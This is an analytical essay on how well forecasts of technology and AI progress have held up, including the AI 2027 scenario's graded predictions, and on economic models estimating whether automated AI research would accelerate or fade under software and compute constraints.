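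The result is less reassuring for AI for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which left out some of the cases where an optimistic forecast would have done worst. Second, AI is improving far faster than any technology in the data. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year, a 2.3-fold improvement, while a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows sevenfold a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, so forecast errors for AI could be much larger than for solar panels.

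### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Farmer and Lafond tested steady exponential trends, but forecasts of an intelligence explosion often need a curve that grows faster. The best-known forecast from such a curve was about the world's population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* that projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

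They argued that humans differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food and multiply more slowly as the bottle fills. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards and may therefore grow faster per head. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The resulting formula is roughly:

population = 179 billion / years left until late 2026

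In the formula, population becomes infinite on a fixed date and doubles each time the number of years left before that date halves. For 1960, with 67 years left, the formula gave about 2.7 billion people, while the actual population was about 3 billion.

The fit was very good, with a typical deviation of about 7% across two thousand years. The stated uncertainty in the final date was five and a half years either way. According to an informal hindcast in the same paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years with the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast seemed to improve steadily as the data accumulated.

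For decades afterwards, the population kept up with the formula. In 1987, Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind the formula around 2000, and by 2026 it was a little over 8 billion.

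The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. In earlier centuries, more food and better technology had meant more surviving children, who grew up to produce more of both. In the twentieth century, prosperity stopped leading to larger families. Birth rates fell early and far in rich countries, where food was plentiful, so scarcity is a poor explanation for the slowdown. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that refits the model, nevertheless attributes the failure to the formula's neglect of finite resources.

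The formula's failure appeared in the growth rate long before it appeared in the size of the population. The formula required growth of about 2.1% a year by 1980 and 3% by 1994. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s, was below 2% by 1980, and was about 1.5% in 1994. The total stayed in line with the forecast only because the population had grown faster in the 1960s than the formula required.

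The small error margin was misleading because it assumed that the curve had the right shape. Even with that shape, the data allowed a wider range of dates than the margin suggested. The same blog post finds that a slightly different exponent fits reasonably well and has the population becoming infinite around 2100. A superexponential fit to AI time horizons has the same weakness and far less history behind it. The failed forecast doesn't rule out such feedback loops, since the population data contained a real one that lasted for centuries. But a close fit can't show whether every part of the loop will keep working.

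### Experts and superforecasters on AI

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

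Four of these questions were about what AI would achieve in tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
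| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four misses, so they are not independent failures. The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide captured by these machines was 32 times the actual amount.

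The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not outperform trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so the result is weaker evidence about a fast-moving field such as AI. It is still a reason for forecasters to start from the trend and depart from it only with evidence.

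Experts were still underestimating AI three years later. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on its hardest tier to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

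That miss was smaller than it looks. One reader pointed out that the tier had only 15 problems at the time, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem, but together they had solved three. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

People who followed AI closely did better. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual outcomes.

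| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

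Respondents' forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Those for Cybench were too low, partly because some respondents judged the test to be hard and did not extend its trend. The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Its starting value was a few months out of date, but even from the correct figure, growth of two to three times a year would have given at most about $19 billion, and actual growth was closer to fivefold.

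Some forecasts have overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score it reports is 37.2%. Another person expected a new kind of model, which would keep learning as it worked, to match GPT-4 within six months, but this did not happen.

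### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario allows a more direct test because it contains dated predictions about the years before an intelligence explosion. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already forecast the next five years of AI in 2021, in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that earlier forecast remarkably accurate but listed some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The forecast's success is weaker evidence than it seems, since people pay attention to old forecasts that turned out well and forget most of the others.

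AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when work on the scenario began, as Lifland explained in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026). So it is reasonable to grade the scenario as a forecast, although its authors never expected every detail to come true.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

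The project used the 65% figure to stretch the scenario's timeline. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI take over coding around the start of 2027, about 20 months later. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 31 months, which moves the date to late 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period between these two events to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

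The percentage depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. The project averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the project considered less informative than capabilities. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the pace in a corrected trajectory and 66% of the pace in the original graph, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published their individual estimates.

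In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Progress may have sped up, but the project had also changed how it measured progress. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which AI had lagged, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It also counted some predicted events as misses, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or prioritized acquiring chips as the scenario described.

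The scenario's intelligence explosion depends on research uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of AI research, and on this measure actual progress was well behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the gap to having overestimated the uplift in early 2025. By late 2025, it thought AI had only just reached that level. If so, uplift did increase during 2025, and the grade is arguably too harsh. But a scenario can be nearly on schedule for revenue and coding tests while the feedback loop behind its later chapters starts from a lower level than assumed.

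### How far the dates move

Forecasts of more distant milestones can't be checked against results yet. One indirect test is whether the forecasters keep revising them. The table shows some recent revisions.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys by AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
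| Metaculus | AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | 2031 (in December 2024) |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 (in April 2025) | 2033 (in July 2025) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 (in December 2025) | Mid-2030 (in April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (in December 2025) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) |

In its 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, the research group AI Impacts found a median forecast of 2047 for when machines could do every task and 2116 for when they could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should not come later than the first. New evidence can't explain the 69-year difference, since both questions were part of the same survey. The difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

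A large revision is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because good forecasters should respond to news. But they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to move to an earlier date next year, they already have a reason to move now. 80,000 Hours reported that the date forecast on Metaculus moved much closer within four years. This looks like slow adjustment to evidence and is consistent with forecasters' underestimation of benchmark scores. However, a single large surprise, such as the success of large language models, could have produced the same shift.

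Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031, and then to 2033. By his own account, the first change followed the results of the AI 2027 timelines model and the second followed corrections to that model, so the revisions were due more to changes in the calculation than to events in the world.

The revisions of early 2026 were based more on events. The AI Futures Project cited the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth. It also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated research would come soon.

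A median that can move by a year and a half in four months isn't reliable to within a year. The wide ranges around the medians have held up better. Lifland's two-year shift on the automated coder, for example, was well within the almost six-decade range he gave in December 2025. Distrusting his own model also helped him. With errors corrected, the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had said 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

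Readers can easily mistake one forecaster's median for another's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains that the project's website originally displayed dates based on Lifland's inputs, but the default was switched to Kokotajlo's after confusion in the press. Someone comparing the two versions could have wrongly concluded that a forecaster had revised his dates.

By August 2026, the project had three ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. They gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is some evidence for the estimates, but the three methods share a model and rely on the same few years of data. The project also admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of a simplified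 version before he set his inputs for coding uplift.

The AI Futures Project expected that another year of data would, on average, narrow the range of likely dates. But it said uncertainty could grow if progress turned out slower than expected, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years.

### From test scores to automated research

The successful forecasts so far have been of benchmark scores and revenue over one to three years, and of the costs of ordinary technologies over longer periods. Nobody has been able to test a forecast of full automation, or of progress that accelerates once AI does the research. The successful forecasts are only partly relevant to these events.

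The track record supports forecasts that assume test scores will keep rising for the next year or two, and anyone who predicts an imminent halt needs a specific reason. The step from high scores to automated research has much less support. The clearest example is RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure how far AI can automate AI research. The survey respondents correctly predicted that AI would pass the human experts' score in 2025. But when the AI Futures Project assessed that year, it found that AI helped a great deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research. Epoch AI explains that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while a real project involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

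Short-term accuracy also reveals little about who is right in the long term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in the short term. In the Persuasion Tournament, correlations between short-term accuracy and views about risks by 2100 were close to zero. Two people can expect the same test scores next year but disagree by decades about when automation will arrive, because one thinks the tests measure most of what research requires and the other thinks they measure little of it.

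The record of past forecasts applies even less to forecasts of acceleration, which predict that the trend will break. Trends usually continue, which is slight evidence against a break in any given year. But almost all of this evidence comes from technologies that could not take over their own development, so it cannot show how likely a break becomes once AI does much of the research.

Some forecasts can soon be tested. In one tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, put the chance of this at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Redwood gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction but wished the company had also said what to expect before then.

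AI 2027 did set such markers. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will multiply the pace of AI software research by 1.9, and the accompanying model puts the 80% time horizon at about three work-weeks by then. METR's tasks are too short to confirm a time horizon that long. The research speedup would be a better test of whether acceleration is near, but it depends on uplift estimates that the AI Futures Project itself considers very uncertain. The project expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

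## Once AI does the research, does progress speed up or fade?

In Chalmers's argument, each machine designs the next, and their capability can keep growing or level off, depending on whether each machine's gain over the last one stays constant or shrinks. The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that reduces this question to a comparison of two numbers. He built it to explain growth in whole economies, and most studies of a software intelligence explosion adapt it.

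### The model

In the AI version, A stands for software quality and E for the amount of research labour. Software quality improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where θ is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ sets how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others, so λ is usually thought to be below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41%.

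The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same workforce can achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

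The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took more and more research effort. In the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or almost thirtyfold in total, while productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year. If β were zero and λ were 1, the growth rate of productivity would have risen almost thirtyfold too. Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1.

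Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the US figures in *Estimating Idea Production* and found that research effort and productivity rose closely together. As a result, 67 years of data are only about as useful as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference to productivity. Anyone who uses these figures to show that ideas get harder to find must therefore assume, reasonably, that researchers drive productivity.

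### When AI supplies the labour

While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. With a fixed workforce and any β above zero, the growth rate falls as software improves. After full automation the workforce consists of AI systems, and better software enlarges it. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Replacing E with kA gives

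growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c combines the constants. A doubling of software quality now has two opposite effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, growth fades.

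The same ratio, r, measures how much software improves as research effort accumulates. If r is 1.4, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.4 doublings of software quality. Under full automation, that improvement expands the research workforce by 1.4 doublings, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of cumulative effort.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the model to work out how fast progress could accelerate. They take their exponents from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation has four steps:

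1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long training efficiency now takes to double through software improvements alone. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

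Most of the acceleration comes late. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ninth about 15 days. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so progress over the 17 months averages only 2.4 times its present speed. If the pattern continued, software quality would become infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling, so the formula must stop being accurate at some point.

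The value of λ is also suspicious, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. The likely cause is that the data barely constrain λ. When Erdil and colleagues made a similar estimate for computer vision, the 90% range for λ was 0.29 to 6.0. They could estimate the ratio r much more precisely than either exponent, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

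### Slow and fast fades

An r below 1 can lead to very different outcomes. The table applies Chan and colleagues' method to three pairs of exponents, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case. The chess values come from Erdil and colleagues' study of a chess program, and the values for the US economy come from Bloom and colleagues.

| Doubling of software quality | AI fields (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | Chess (λ = 0.39, β = 0.48) | US economy (λ = 1, β = 3.1) |
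|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 19 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.1 months | 7 years |
| Sixth | 1.1 months | 6.0 months | 540 years |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 7.2 months | 43,000 years |

If AI research resembled research in the whole economy, automating it would lead to two or three doublings, and then progress would nearly stop. With the chess values, r is about 0.83 and each doubling takes only 6% longer than the last. Nine doublings then take 52 months instead of the 40 they would take at a constant pace, and the pace takes more than six years to halve. In the first year or two, an observer could hardly tell this slowdown from steady growth.

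The fade also starts from whatever pace automation brings about, but the 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI takes over. If the research workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger, progress would become about 15 times as fast, using the chess value of λ. The nine doublings would then take three and a half months, even though each would be slower than the last. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but this example suggests that a one-time jump could also compress years of progress into months, at least if the formula holds for such a sudden change.

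The fade also depends on the assumption that the stock of chips stays fixed. If the compute for running AI researchers doubled every year instead, the chess values would give a steady 4.7 doublings of software quality a year, compared with about 2.7 at today's pace. Epoch AI calls the fixed stock a conservative assumption in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, its summary of research by Erdil and colleagues.

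### Estimating r from two growth rates

Researchers can't observe r directly, but a simple method needs only two growth rates. If software quality and research effort both grow exponentially, the growth rate of A is constant, so E^λ/A^β must be constant too. That requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

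For the US economy, dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got about 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same idea to OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that each year staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models tripled. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. They combined staff and compute into one measure of effort by weighting compute by its share of research spending, which they guessed was about two thirds. If staff account for the remaining third, effort grew at a rate of about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

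Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort can give a badly wrong answer when growth has not been steady. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and efficiency by how much less computation the program needed to play equally well. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full model to the detailed history, r was only 0.83.

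The simple method, which divides the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort, went wrong because it attributes all progress to growth in effort. A team that never grows still improves its software, and the method would give it an infinite r because its effort growth is zero. The method is therefore most likely to overstate r in fields where effort has grown slowly.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

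For most software, researchers have only an average rate of improvement over many years. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields with Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r was very wide, from 0.03 to 37, with values above and below 1 equally likely. They then updated it with a single figure for each field. Ho and Whitfill used the same approach for their three fields and measured effort by the number of published papers.

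| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
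| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None given |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | Research inputs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

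The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except for Tadepalli's, which covers 95%. Tadepalli's figure covers only one of the two conditions in that paper's model. The other is about how quickly AI learns to do more research tasks.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent. Both sets of estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning use similar data and the same method. The highest figure, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues took a published finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with Moore's law to get a doubling time of two years.

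Epoch AI gives more weight to its estimate of r for chess because the chess data are best. That estimate is below 1, but only by slightly more than one standard error, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. Developers may also run more tests when ideas look promising. Effort would then partly follow progress instead of causing it, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Chess programs may also be a poor guide to AI research, which has many more possible directions.

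Forethought, a research organisation, has published two further studies. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden ran their model many times, drawing parameter values from log-uniform distributions, which make a value between 0.5 and 1 as likely as one between 1 and 2. This is a sensible way to treat numbers that researchers know only to within a factor of several, though the results still depend on the ranges chosen.

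### Which way the errors push

The AI estimates are probably too high because they cover years when compute grew rapidly, and some software improvements help only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is plentiful than when it is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithms for the initial stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. In logarithmic terms, progress at small scale was less than half as fast.

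An estimate based on papers attributes all of this progress to researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would not have the larger computers that make new algorithms worthwhile. Experiments also need compute, which could lower r further, and one correction by Ho and Whitfill brings all their estimates of r below 1.

Counting papers or their authors can bias the estimate of r in either direction. Missing some researchers doesn't matter if their number grows at the same rate as the number counted, but different groups grow at different rates and borrow each other's ideas. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision research, and a count of language papers leaves that research out.

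Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research inside AI companies. If so, a measure based only on companies overstates the growth of research effort and makes r too low, which may be true of the 0.96 estimate. A count of papers leaves out company staff who train models without publishing. If their number grew faster than the number of papers, the count understates the growth of effort and makes r too high.

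It is harder to say whether r rises or falls when training efficiency is used as a proxy for the ability to run more researchers. In the model, doubling software quality doubles the research workforce. This holds for inference efficiency, because halving the cost of running a model lets a company run twice as many copies. But the estimates for computer vision and language models use training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning use the amount of practice a system needs. Better training efficiency mostly gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one.

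Chan and colleagues assume that such a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. With their exponents, growth still accelerates if each doubling of training efficiency is worth at least 65% more researchers. The true figure could be much higher, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one. But it could also be lower. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, so an r based on intelligence might be smaller.

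Leaving out post-training, which covers improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason through problems, makes estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore these gains, as well as better software for letting models use tools. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that initial training became three times as efficient each year, and two estimates that the whole process became 3.5 and ten times as efficient each year. Combined with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the growth in effort at OpenAI, these rates give r values of 0.96, 1.09 and 2.0. The last two differ mostly because researchers measure progress in different ways.

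The errors from compute and post-training bias the estimates in opposite directions, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across 1, the threshold for acceleration. The published figures make acceleration plausible, but a central estimate of 1.2 or 1.9 is weak evidence that it would happen.

### Beyond the range of the data

Even a correct value of r might not predict what happens when the workforce multiplies within months, because economists have checked the model mainly against growth rates of a few percent a year. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the effective workforce doubles in about two weeks by the end.

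The formula implies that enough workers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much a larger workforce can achieve at once. This version avoids the problem, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

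Physical limits will also push r below 1 eventually. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would be 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The nine doublings in the 17-month calculation multiply efficiency by 512, which is less than three factors of ten. On those assumptions, progress could become ten times as fast well before software neared its limits.

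## Could a shortage of computing power or data stop the acceleration?

In Jones's model, more research labour always means faster progress. But AI research needs chips as well as labour, because researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million paid for the final training runs behind released models. The other 90% went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and similar work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of similar proportions for Chinese companies.

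If the stock of chips stayed fixed during a software intelligence explosion, some of the extra AI labour could make up for experiments that there isn't enough computing power to run, for example by designing each test more carefully or discarding weak ideas before anyone tries them. How much research would speed up depends on the extent to which labour can replace experiments.

### Labour and compute in one formula

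Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, which takes the place of labour in Jones's model. K is the compute available for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

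Suppose labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, and labour then grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows in these and other cases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
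|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu work out what each case implies after full automation. If σ is above 1, compute stops mattering in the long run, and acceleration depends on r alone. If σ equals 1, acceleration requires r multiplied by labour's weight to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about a third, which brings all their estimates of r below 1 once corrected; even an r of 1.9 becomes about 0.6. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

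A σ below 1 still leaves room for a burst of progress. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The first doubling of software quality would then take four and a half days instead of four and a half months. If each later doubling took twice as long as the one before, as a β of about 1 implies, software quality would double five times in less than five months, compared with almost two years at today's pace. The sixth doubling would be slower than doublings are now. That might just count as an intelligence explosion. With a σ of 0.5, the same calculation gives a gain of only about two months over today's pace.

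In practice, the supply of chips would also not stay fixed for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If labour and compute were strong complements, the pace of research would depend more on this growth than on the number of AI researchers.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that AI did none of the research labour in this period and that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. The formula then implies:

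ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher. With a σ of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much. Changes in relative prices therefore show how readily companies replace one input with the other.

In the basic version, K is the raw amount of research compute. This gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute are good substitutes.

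The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its leading models. That number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well smaller tests predict large runs. If both kinds of compute grow tenfold, the number stays the same. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

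The results differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while the rapid growth of models made near-frontier experiments more expensive. Companies bought so much more compute that the share of their spending on staff fell, as one would expect if compute and researchers were substitutes. But that share fell even though experiments became more expensive, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

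Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

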